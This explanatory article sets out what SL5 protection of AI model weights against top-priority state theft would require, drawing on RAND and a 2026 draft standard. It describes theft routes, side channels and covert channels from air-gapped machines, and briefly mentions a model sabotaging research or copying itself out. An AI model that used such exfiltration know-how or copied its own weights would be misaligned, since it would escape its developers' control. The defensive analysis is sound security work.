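# Protecting AI model weights against top-priority state operations

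## What does it mean to protect model weights from a top-priority state operation?

Weights are the learned numbers inside an AI model. Training starts with random values and adjusts them little by little, using a vast body of text and other data, until the model answers well. Everything the model has learned to do, from translating a letter to writing software, is stored in these numbers, which are kept in files that a computer can copy like any others.

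A copy of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its time) would be worth a great deal to a foreign government. Of the several levels of protection against such theft, the hardest to reach is Security Level 5, or SL5, which means protection against the world's most capable intelligence services when they have made the theft one of their top priorities. The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for reaching SL5, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on AI laboratories, data-centre firms and government specialists.

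### Why thieves want the weights, and how size helps the defender

Training is the expensive part of making a model. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and training also relies on data and years of accumulated research. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this and, according to RAND, needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. In 2024, the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief might be able to infer the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, from the weights.

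The developer's monitoring and usage limits don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights, because it runs on someone else's machines. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its learned refusals, and nobody can recall it. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

The size of the weights favours the defender. A frontier model takes up terabytes of storage, which makes a copy easier to notice and stop on its way out. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a connection limited to a million bits a second would need about three months to transfer it. But a terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive, and if the files are encrypted, a thief who already has the encrypted copy needs only the key, which is a few dozen characters long. The developer also cannot simply keep the weights offline, because paying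 customers expect answers at any hour and the weights have to be on running machines that take requests from outside.

Research ideas lack even this natural "size defense", according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to keep training techniques secret. The attention mechanism, a central component of modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. However, a stolen idea is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, whereas a stolen weight file can be used immediately.

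### How RAND built its scale

RAND's scale is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two studied insider threats.

The researchers first sorted attacking operations into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by staff, money, time and prior access. They then listed 38 routes, in nine categories, by which someone could get at the weights. They included a route if there was evidence of its use against real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret.

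| Category | Routes | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw to make a machine obey the attacker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password, or guessing it |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate weakness in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine |
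| AI-specific routes | 5 | Reconstructing or imitating a model from its answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, stray signals, entry to disconnected networks |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A compromised supplier of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, an agent who applies for a job |

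For each route and each class of attacker, experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. After several rounds of comment and some in-person workshops, RAND set each score at what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. These scores largely determined which defences each security level includes. A measure against a given route first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1. Eight of the 38 routes were feasible only for the top two classes, so only a company that worries about states needs to defend against them.

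The method is weakest at the top of the scale, which is the part SL5 depends on. Experts agreed fairly closely about what lesser attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national-security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The estimates for the top of the scale are therefore informed judgement, and RAND warns that they may understate the threat.

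### OC5, SL5 and the words "plausibly" and "most"

OC5 covers operations with roughly the capability of up to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of as much as $1 billion for that one operation. Their expertise is "years ahead of the (public) state of the art" in fields including hacking, human intelligence and physical operations. They start with state-level infrastructure and with access that their service has developed over decades, and the state can give them legal cover and intercept communications for them. RAND reserves the class for the most capable states' few highest-priority operations.

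OC4, the class below, is capped at 100 people, one year and $10 million, and the top states can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. An OC5 operation at its maximum budget costs about as much as a hundred OC4 operations at theirs, which suggests how badly a government must want the target. These numbers are plausible. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

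Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to one class of attacker. A system at the four lower levels can likely thwart amateurs (SL1), most professional opportunists (SL2), criminal syndicates and insiders (SL3), or most standard operations by leading state services (SL4). For SL5, RAND requires only that the protection "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states (the OC5 class).

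The wording changes from "likely" to "plausibly", so a laboratory that did everything on RAND's list would have a reasonable argument that its weights were safe, but not proof. The word "most" matters just as much, because a single successful operation is enough to steal the weights. If five independent operations targeted the same weights and the defence had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would stop four out of five on average, but the chance of at least one succeeding would be about two in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

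Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's description of the attacker almost unchanged. It is an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access developed over decades. Their one-line definition of SL5 keeps RAND's "plausibly" but drops the "most" before "top-priority operations", so it reads as a stronger promise than the original. They also explain why a state might mount such an operation. Their main case is a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research. The model's value then comes increasingly from that research and less from serving customers, and a rival state would want either to have the model or to keep others from having it.

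RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the state is foreign. A laboratory has a much harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against companies in its territory.

### What sets this attacker apart

States are hard to defend against partly because they may hold dozens of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. Single zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to RAND, so a well-funded criminal group can afford one or two. A state can also obtain them without buying them. Chinese law, for instance, requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the company responsible. RAND contrasts an attacker who has 2 zero-days with one who has 50. Monitoring software and a modest second line of defence can be effective against the first attacker, but they may not be against the second, because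 they have flaws of their own that the attacker may be able to exploit.

The number of flaws to find depends on the trusted code base, meaning all the hardware, firmware (the low-level code inside devices) and software whose failure could break a system's security. It can be very large. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 policy proposal by Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, says the codebases of leading AI laboratories run to as much as billions of lines. Only some of that code could expose the weights if it failed, but it is hard to know which part without a deliberate effort to separate it from the rest.

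RAND scored attackers' abilities as of 2024, and AI has since changed what attackers can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos completed every task in CyBench, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws on its own. States may therefore not remain the only attackers with large stocks of zero-days, though defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own code.

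RAND thinks the common practice of measuring security by the cost of a break-in is misleading when the attacker is a state. A way into a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but intelligence services keep such tools in stock and use them repeatedly, so one more operation costs them far less than building the capability from nothing.

Many attacks don't rely on software flaws. A side channel leaks information through a system's physical behaviour, such as its timing or power use. Researchers have extracted decryption keys this way from outside the room, using equipment that cost $3,000. Many experts consider side channels too slow to carry terabytes of weights, but a key is short enough to leak this way. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world, removes the easiest way in and out, but people still carry devices across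 it.

Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of a state combining such means. It used at least four zero-days. According to Yahoo News reporting cited by RAND, the operation also involved attacking five suppliers and setting up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant.

Intelligence services can recruit or place human agents more easily than outsiders tend to assume. An officer approaching an employee can pose as a campaigner for openness or for slower AI development, whichever suits the employee's convictions. Services also train people for years before placing them as job candidates. Because many employers select on similar criteria, an agent will often be suitable even if the training began long before the service chose a target.

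The same patience also works in supply chain attacks. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG, which gave them access to dozens of countries' secrets for decades. The most violent attacks on RAND's list are armed break-ins and military takeovers. These are costly and invite retaliation, but states already have people trained to carry them out.

### Theft, tampering and sabotage

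RAND's 2024 report deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, while Thiergart and colleagues cover a wider set of assets. These include "covered models", which pass a capability threshold the laboratory has set for SL5 protection, and research and software that would help an adversary build something comparable. They also include a model's inputs, through which an attacker could plant hidden behaviour, and its outputs, from which an attacker could train an imitation. Thiergart and colleagues want confidentiality (no outsider reads them), integrity (no outsider alters them) and availability (they work when the laboratory needs them) for all of these assets. They also count the model itself as a possible insider, in case it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, though the first draft has no measures specific to that threat.

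Nevo also separates theft from malicious modification and sabotage. His example is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a foreign power plants in peacetime for use in a war. The backdoor doesn't hurt the developer's profits in the meantime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

The defences against these threats only partly overlap. A tight limit on outgoing data slows the theft of terabytes but does not stop a poisoned file from coming in, so the laboratory also has to screen what enters and check what runs. A saboteur may not need to read or move any data. Some goals also conflict. RAND's version of SL5 ranks security so far above availability that engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. The choice of threat also affects construction. Thiergart and colleagues base their building designs on US rules for intelligence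 facilities, and which rules apply depends on whether the laboratory is guarding only against the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also against sabotage and the theft of its research.

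## What do the published specifications require?

Two public documents, the SL5 benchmark in RAND's 2024 report and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, describe in detail what SL5 would involve. Their basic designs are similar. The weights stay in a small, guarded area with no connection to the internet. People and programs elsewhere can use the model only through narrow channels, and nobody working alone can handle the weights. Both designs use several defences because a top state will probably get past some of them.

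### RAND's benchmark

RAND's five benchmarks list the estimated minimum measures for each security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes everything required by the levels below it. The measures for SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor logins, prompt software updates and keeping track of every copy of the weights. SL3 adds defences against the company's own staff. Researchers can no longer read the weight files from their own computers, and at most 20 people can copy them. At SL4 the weights move to physically separate machines, and the security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of state-level hacking. The team can veto product decisions, and the company vets its investors.

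SL5 adds 17 measures to these. The most demanding is what RAND calls "extreme isolation", which a laboratory can achieve in two ways. It can keep the weights on a completely isolated network and require several people to approve anything that leaves. Or it can put the weights in devices modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys on request but never releases them. RAND expects laboratories to train models on the isolated network and serve customers from the HSM-like devices, though it knew of no such device.

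Many of the other measures cover the people and equipment around the weights. Armed guards protect the area at all times, and authorised staff can work on the system only with a trusted colleague present. Staff inspect every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. They physically remove or disable cameras, speakers and antennas, because an intruder could turn them back on if they were only disabled in software. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support, which makes them harder to threaten or extort.

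RAND also wants the encryption keys to be irrecoverable. Most companies have a procedure for employees who lose a password, but an attacker could exploit it by imitating or pressuring the people who run it. RAND's rule allows no such procedure, so if a key is lost, the data are lost forever. That is a serious risk when the data cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. A laboratory can reduce it by keeping more than one copy, which RAND allows, but each copy needs the same protection.

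The laboratory must write all its software itself or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. It must buy hardware only from makers that similarly well-informed sources have vetted and continue to vet. Any system with access to the weights needs protection equivalent to the US rules for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), which cover some of the government's most closely held intelligence, but it does not need government accreditation.

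RAND describes the benchmarks as rough guidance, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which ones contributed most to security, so a laboratory that can afford only half the measures has little guidance on which to choose.

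### The draft standard and its authors

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of its controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation decide which. An overlay fills in such blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. For this control, the draft specifies operations on the most capable models and their keys, and it requires one of the two people approving any operation on the weights to belong to the most heavily vetted group of staff. Organisations that already use the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add.

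Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers 43 controls in ten families. Fourteen of them concern buying equipment and managing suppliers, and ten of those mostly refer to NIST's existing supply chain guidance. The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings, chips and staff, because the aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A laboratory could therefore satisfy all 43 controls and still be well short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add the remaining controls later, starting from those the US Department of Defense already requires for classified cloud services.

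The draft has six authors: Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a machine-security specialist listed only as Guy. *About The Security Level 5 Task Force* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes a small core team, founded in March 2025, that leads a technical group of about 100 people. Security leaders from the AI industry also advise the team. It wants laboratories to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to.

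According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit whose chief executive is Reiner. Thiergart now heads an organisation called Security Level 5, which is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. The laboratories' involvement makes it more likely that engineers could work under the rules, but it also means that companies that would have to pay for the measures helped to shape them.

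The web edition was updated on 4 June 2026 but is still version 0.1, with the same six authors and 43 controls. Three of its chapters, the SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model*, *Security Architecture Overview* and *Open Questions*, match the March text, so the update did not change the basic design.

### From the outer network to the weights

The draft's design has one network inside another. The laboratory develops, trains and internally uses its most capable models on the outer one, the SL5 Network. This network is air-gapped but can span several sites connected by encrypted links, including offices far from the data centre.

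This network contains the Weight Enclaves, which are isolated networks for systems that need direct access to the weights, including the machines that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so researchers cannot log in and run untested code. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and enclaves cannot connect directly to each other. A hard limit on outgoing data keeps the weights from leaving over the network, and larger transfers go on encrypted physical media. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges that these restrictions might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

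Red Zones are hardened areas that follow the US construction rules for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building for highly classified intelligence. All SL5 Network equipment must be inside a Red Zone, including the terminals in remote offices.

Suppose a researcher in such an office wants the model to design an experiment. The request goes over an encrypted link to the data centre and through a controlled interface into the Weight Enclave, where the weights remain and the model drafts a plan. Software in the enclave can strip out the model's intermediate reasoning to save outgoing capacity, and only the short plan returns to the outer network. Less capable models on that network can write the experiment's code and run it in a confined environment, even if no human has fully reviewed the code, and the researcher gets the result.

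Data from outside, such as new training text, first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors scan it for material designed to corrupt or trick a model, and people review what the detectors flag. The task force admits that even the best available detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

The draft's rules for Red Zones seem hard to reconcile with ordinary research, and it does not resolve the conflict. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers, the custodians of the weights, can enter a Red Zone without an escort. Since every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, a researcher in any lower tier would need a custodian alongside them throughout the working day. A laboratory would have to either vet most of its researchers as custodians, which defeats the purpose of a small top tier, or employ many escorts.

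### How the two compare

| | SL5 benchmark (2024) | Draft SL5 standard (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | An isolated network, or HSM-like devices that can also serve customers | An air-gapped network with Weight Enclaves inside it and no public service |
| Hardware | Closely vetted suppliers; mathematical proof that key components work correctly | AI chips that protect their data even from the computer they sit in; shielded racks |
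| People | Nobody alone with the system; bodyguards for key staff | Five vetting tiers; two authorised people present in Red Zones |
| Who certifies | No government accreditation; outside experts test the defences | For buildings, the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager |
| Left undefined | What the eight security layers are; how the HSM-like devices would work | The limit on outgoing data; the strength of shielding; how far apart enclaves must be |

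RAND's proposal and the draft differ most in what the laboratory can do with a protected model. If anyone can build RAND's HSM-like devices, they would let the laboratory sell access to the model. The draft does not provide for outside customers, because Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that uses its best model mainly for its own research. A company following the draft could sell access only to other, less sensitive models.

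Both specifications have weak certification requirements. RAND at least calls for outside testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. Under the draft, an employee of the laboratory certifies the building, and the SL5 Task Force lists as an open question whether this gives any meaningful assurance.

Some of the other open questions affect construction. The task force has not settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much radio signal the shielded racks must block. An architect would need to know both before drawing up plans, but the document is meant to let laboratories start building early. The task force also doubts whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. If they cannot, the remote offices would have to be removed from the design.

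### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

RAND's last requirement for SL5 is eight independent security layers, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. An independent security layer is a defence that should hold even if every other defence has failed. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. RAND chose a high number because a top state can quickly produce zero-days and unexpected methods, but it doesn't name the layers or explain why there should be exactly eight.

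Eight mediocre layers could together make a very good defence if their failures were independent. If each layer failed against a top state half the time, all eight would fail together in 0.5⁸ of attempts, or about 0.4 per cent.

Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single cause defeats all eight layers at once, such as an administrator with access to everything or a flaw in a chip that every layer uses. The attacker's chance of success becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.004, or about 5.4 per cent, nearly fourteen times as high. Four layers with no common weakness would be almost as good, since they would all fail in 6.25 per cent of attempts. Adding eight more layers would reduce the 5.4 per cent only to 5.0, while reducing the chance of the common cause from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce it to about 1.4.

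These percentages are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Once there are several layers, common causes of failure account for almost all the remaining risk, so the layers' independence matters more than their number. Real attackers increase this risk because they look for a common cause instead of attacking the layers one by one. For instance, an attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights can ignore all the layers around the official one.

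Thiergart and colleagues require independence at particular points rather than a set number of layers. Each link between sites must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic. The limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave is physical and is meant to hold even if the monitoring software has missed the intruder. These requirements are easier to check than a count of layers, though two manufacturers may still buy the same chip or use the same cryptographic code.

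### What existing standards leave out

General security frameworks don't set a fixed level of protection. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, for instance, leaves each organisation to define its own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable when a company is mainly protecting its own money, but two AI companies could both follow the framework and reach very different conclusions about how to stop a foreign state. RAND also concludes that the sector rules for American critical infrastructure do not reliably keep states out, because US intelligence agencies believe that several foreign services can penetrate and disrupt that infrastructure.

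Companies that handle US government data have to meet stricter standards, and RAND uses several of these as minimums. SL3 includes SP 800-171, the standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. SL4 includes the High level of FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud services. Each is one of many requirements at its level, so a data centre that meets FedRAMP High has done only part of what SL4 requires, and a smaller part of what SL5 requires.

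The closest existing standard for a whole data centre is Impact Level 6, which the Department of Defense uses for cloud companies that handle information classified as Secret. Impact Level 6 combines FedRAMP High with further rules for national security systems and classified information. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for selecting SL5 controls, starts from this level, as the full version of the draft standard will. But Secret is one level below Top Secret, RAND's benchmark for SL5. The draft standard closes some of this gap by basing its building rules on those for SCIFs.

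Even the rules for secret information don't cover some problems specific to AI, so Thiergart and colleagues added a limit on outgoing data based on the model's size, screening for text designed to corrupt a model, and detailed security requirements for AI chips. Their draft also requires hardened, alarmed conduits for all traffic from a Weight Enclave, encrypted or not, whereas a SCIF needs them only for cables that carry unencrypted data out of the protected area.

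RAND specifies that the tamper-proof casing of its HSM-like devices should meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, but that standard has only four levels. RAND adds that meeting this requirement may not be enough and that laboratories should ask national security agencies for advice. Anyone designing such a device would therefore still need a specification that no public standard supplies.

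## How would the building keep intruders out and signals in?

Thiergart and colleagues treat physical security as the foundation for every other SL5 protection. Their Red Zones follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's rule for building SCIFs. The construction details come from a companion volume, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). These rules keep information in as well as people out, because sound, light and radio waves can carry secrets through an ordinary wall to someone outside the building.

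### Walls, doors and guards

A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must meet without gaps, so a partition that stops at a false ceiling, as many office walls do, would fail. Builders have to preserve the barrier wherever a duct, power line or sprinkler pipe passes through it. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires one, in which case the window must not open and must be shielded against both radio and light. The walls must also meet a soundproofing grade called Sound Group 3 or 4. Someone outside a Group 3 wall may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it, while a Group 4 wall reduces even a radio at full volume to a faint noise or none. Outer layers, such as a fence and controlled areas, give the laboratory a chance to detect intruders before they reach the Red Zone.

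Every entrance is a mantrap, a small chamber between two interlocking doors. It holds people while the system checks their identity by more than one method, and sensors detect anyone who tries to slip in behind them. Two authorised people must be present at all times. This presumably means whenever anyone is inside, since the draft also includes motion detectors, which are useful only in an empty room. The laboratory logs everything that escorted visitors do.

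ICD 705 also limits how long guards can take to respond to an alarm. They have 15 minutes if staff have locked the secret material in approved containers, and 5 minutes if it is in the open. Servers that run a model around the clock can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply to a data hall. That limit helps against copying, because an intruder copying one gigabyte a second would get about 300 gigabytes in five minutes, only part of a model that takes up terabytes. It helps much less against someone who plants a small device and leaves.

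None of the draft's three physical protection controls requires armed guards, though a remote site would probably need guards of some kind on the premises to meet a five-minute limit. RAND's SL5 benchmark does require armed guards. It also calls for frequent device inspections, which matter because hostile hardware can look ordinary. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

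### How computers leak

A changing electric current produces electromagnetic waves, and the currents in a computer change with the data it is processing. Intelligence services call the resulting signals compromising emanations, and TEMPEST is the government name for the protections against them. The machine's power draw also changes with the data, so someone who can measure its supply line may learn what it is doing. Some components vibrate slightly as their load varies, making a faint sound. Screens and indicator lamps give off light, which can leave through a window or reflect off a wall.

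The Dutch engineer Wim van Eck made the problem public in 1985. Using a television set and some inexpensive electronics, he reconstructed the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. He found that this could work from hundreds of metres away. In 2013 the cryptographers Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered a 4,096-bit decryption key from a laptop within an hour by recording the high-pitched noise of its power circuits. They used a mobile phone next to the laptop or a better microphone four metres away.

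The leak in both cases was small, either a screenful of text or a single key. A laboratory's office terminals display research plans and its servers hold keys, so both results apply directly to SL5. It is harder to say whether an eavesdropper could also obtain the model.

### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Researchers have tried to recover both a network's structure (the type, size and order of its layers) and its weights. The structure is far easier to recover because each kind of layer uses the chip in its own way for a certain time, and these stages show up in the emissions as steps. Changing one weight alters the signal by only a tiny amount, amid the noise of thousands of simultaneous calculations.

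*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) reports that a cheap magnetic sensor could recover the full structure of several well-known image-recognition networks. Such a sensor has to sit within millimetres of the power cable of the graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Xiao, Feng and colleagues extended the range to about six metres by using radio emissions instead (*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, 2026).

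Researchers tested five consumer GPUs with an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack. On 260 networks new to their system, it identified the layer type correctly for 97.6 per cent of the signal and estimated 94 per cent of the layer settings correctly. It needed about an eighth of a second of signal on average. In distance tests with one card, accuracy on layer types was 86.7 per cent at five metres and 42.3 per cent at seven. A concrete wall made little difference.

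An AI data centre would be a much harder target. Each test involved a single card, and the networks were small by current standards. Laboratories spread a frontier model over many chips, a case Xiao and colleagues left to future work. Accuracy on layer types fell to about 70 per cent when they trained their system on one generation of card and tested it on another. A busy Wi-Fi router a metre away reduced accuracy by nearly nine percentage points.

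A thief who knows a model's structure still needs the weights to run it, so the structure alone is worth much less than the weights. It can, however, help an attacker imitate or fool the model. In one test, knowing the structure raised the success rate of images designed to mislead a classifier by about 20 percentage points.

Researchers have also recovered weights at very close range. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) extracted parameters of real-world image networks from the emissions of small GPUs made for devices outside data centres. The attack targeted a GPU's general-purpose circuits and took millions of recordings. Its follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), was the first to extract weights from tensor cores, the specialised circuits that large models rely on. The researchers held a probe over the bare silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small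 Nvidia computer, while it ran a two-layer image network. They recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, using between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings on average.

Those 288 weights take up 288 bytes, and a two-terabyte model is about seven billion times as large. The experimenters also chose the network's inputs and set most of them to zero so that they could isolate one weight at a time. This doesn't work on a language model, because it converts each word into a fixed set of numbers before the calculation begins.

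In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, with a pane of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one trial, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The weights therefore leak through the air, but Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak is "not yet practical".

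The paper's estimate of the computing needed gives a better idea of how far away a real theft is. Without the seven known weights, an attacker would have to consider up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for every weight, and check each one against thousands of recordings. For a model with a trillion weights, this search would probably take more computing power than training the model did. A better method might shrink the search. An attacker would also have far fewer weights to recover if they wanted only the small set of changes a company had made to an openly available model, but that shortcut does not apply to a frontier laboratory's own model.

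Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, similarly concludes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover a model's weights when there are billions of them. He expects attackers to collect coarser information instead, such as how many weights are zero or how precisely the model stores them, and use it to help train an imitation. That would be a real loss to the laboratory, but the attacker would still need data and computing power to train the imitation.

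### Malware that uses the machine as a transmitter

An attacker who has already got malicious software onto an isolated machine can do more than listen to its emissions. The software can deliberately vary the machine's activity so that the emissions carry a message. This covert channel also avoids the draft's limit on outgoing data, which applies only to the network connection.

Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built many of these channels. One from 2016 encodes data in the noise of a cooling fan and sends up to 900 bits an hour to a phone up to eight metres away. Another from 2024 turns a computer's memory into a weak radio transmitter that sends up to 1,000 bits a second over a few metres.

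In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) sent data from GPUs using software that varies a card's workload. This changes the magnetic field around the card's power cable, and a nearby sensor picks up the changes. They reached 133 bits a second on three consumer cards, with fewer than 1.2 per cent of the bits wrong. The magnetic signal travelled at most 35 centimetres, but it passed through walls and out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The same software also produces radio signals, which a directional antenna received at the same rate from 14 metres away, though shielding can block them.

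The danger depends on what the attacker wants to send. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long, whereas two terabytes of weights come to 16 trillion bits.

| Channel | Bits per second | Range | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan noise | 0.25 | 8 metres | 17 minutes | 2 million years |
| GPU magnetic field | 133 | 35 centimetres | 2 seconds | 3,800 years |
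| Radio signal from memory | 1,000 | A few metres | A quarter of a second | 500 years |
| Hypothetical faster channel | 500,000 | – | Less than a thousandth of a second | 1 year |

Transmission errors would hardly protect a key. At an error rate of 1.2 per cent, about three bits of a 256-bit key would arrive wrong, and the software could correct them by sending the key several times. Emissions therefore threaten keys, passwords and short research secrets much more than they threaten the weights. A state that obtained a key could use it to decrypt files from, say, a stolen backup.

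The figure of 500 years is for one machine, and a data centre contains thousands. If 500 of them each sent a different part of the model at 1,000 bits a second, they could finish in about a year, and an OC5 operation can last for several. The attacker would need malware on all 500 machines, receivers close by for the whole year and some way to stop the signals from interfering with each other. Varying the workload would also probably slow the model down, which its operators might notice. An attacker with that much control over the machines would likely have an easier way to take the weights, but a slow transmission rate is still not enough protection on its own.

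The published laboratory experiments mostly used one or a few ordinary computers, with the receiver close by and the malware already installed. Getting malware onto an isolated machine is a separate problem, though states have solved it before. But small university teams ran these experiments with inexpensive equipment. An intelligence service would have better receivers and perhaps unpublished methods.

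### Distance, filters and shielded racks

The simplest protection is distance. US TEMPEST guidance defines inspectable space as the area around the equipment where an eavesdropper could not practically operate, or where the organisation has the legal right to find and remove a listening device. Sites with less than 20 metres of it fall into Zone A, and those with 20 to 100 metres into Zone B. A building can make up for a lack of space with shielding that weakens the signal as much as the missing distance would.

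Thiergart and colleagues have not decided which zone their Red Zones belong to, and the answer may vary widely between sites. A data centre in open country can have a fence hundreds of metres from its machines. But the draft also allows remote offices in places such as San Francisco, where the neighbours may be on the other side of a wall or ceiling. Such an office contains no weights, but its screens display the model's output, and with neighbours that close it could well need heavier shielding than the data centre.

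Distance inside the building also helps. Magnetic fields from a power cable fade much faster than radio waves, so a receiver for the GPU channel would have to be almost touching the rack. One experiment used a receiver hidden in a drawer beside the cage. Escorts, searches and weekly inspections therefore help defend against emissions by making it hard to leave a receiver that close.

The next protection is red/black separation. Engineers call equipment and cables "red" if they carry secrets in readable form, and "black" if they carry only encrypted or harmless data. If the two kinds of cable run side by side, the red cable's signal can jump to the black one and travel out of the building. Installers therefore keep them apart and put filters on the lines that leave the red area. Power lines need the same treatment because variations in a server's demand travel back along its supply, so the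 draft calls for a dedicated, conditioned power supply.

The draft's only citation for this subject is TEMPEST/1-92, a 1992 document about testing equipment in a laboratory. A builder would also need its companion, TEMPEST/2-95, which contains the government's installation guidance, including how to separate red and black cables.

The strongest measure is to put the machines in shielded racks. For systems in a Weight Enclave that process the most capable models, Thiergart and colleagues specify enclosures that meet NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification. It covers frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz and requires attenuation of up to 100 decibels. A 100-decibel reduction cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

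Some SCIFs are secure rooms without radio shielding. The ICD 705 construction recommendations will not achieve the performance that NSA 94-106 requires, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. A government TEMPEST specialist assesses the risk at each site and advises how much shielding it needs. The draft's list of adaptations includes no replacement for this specialist, whose judgement a company may find hard to supply.

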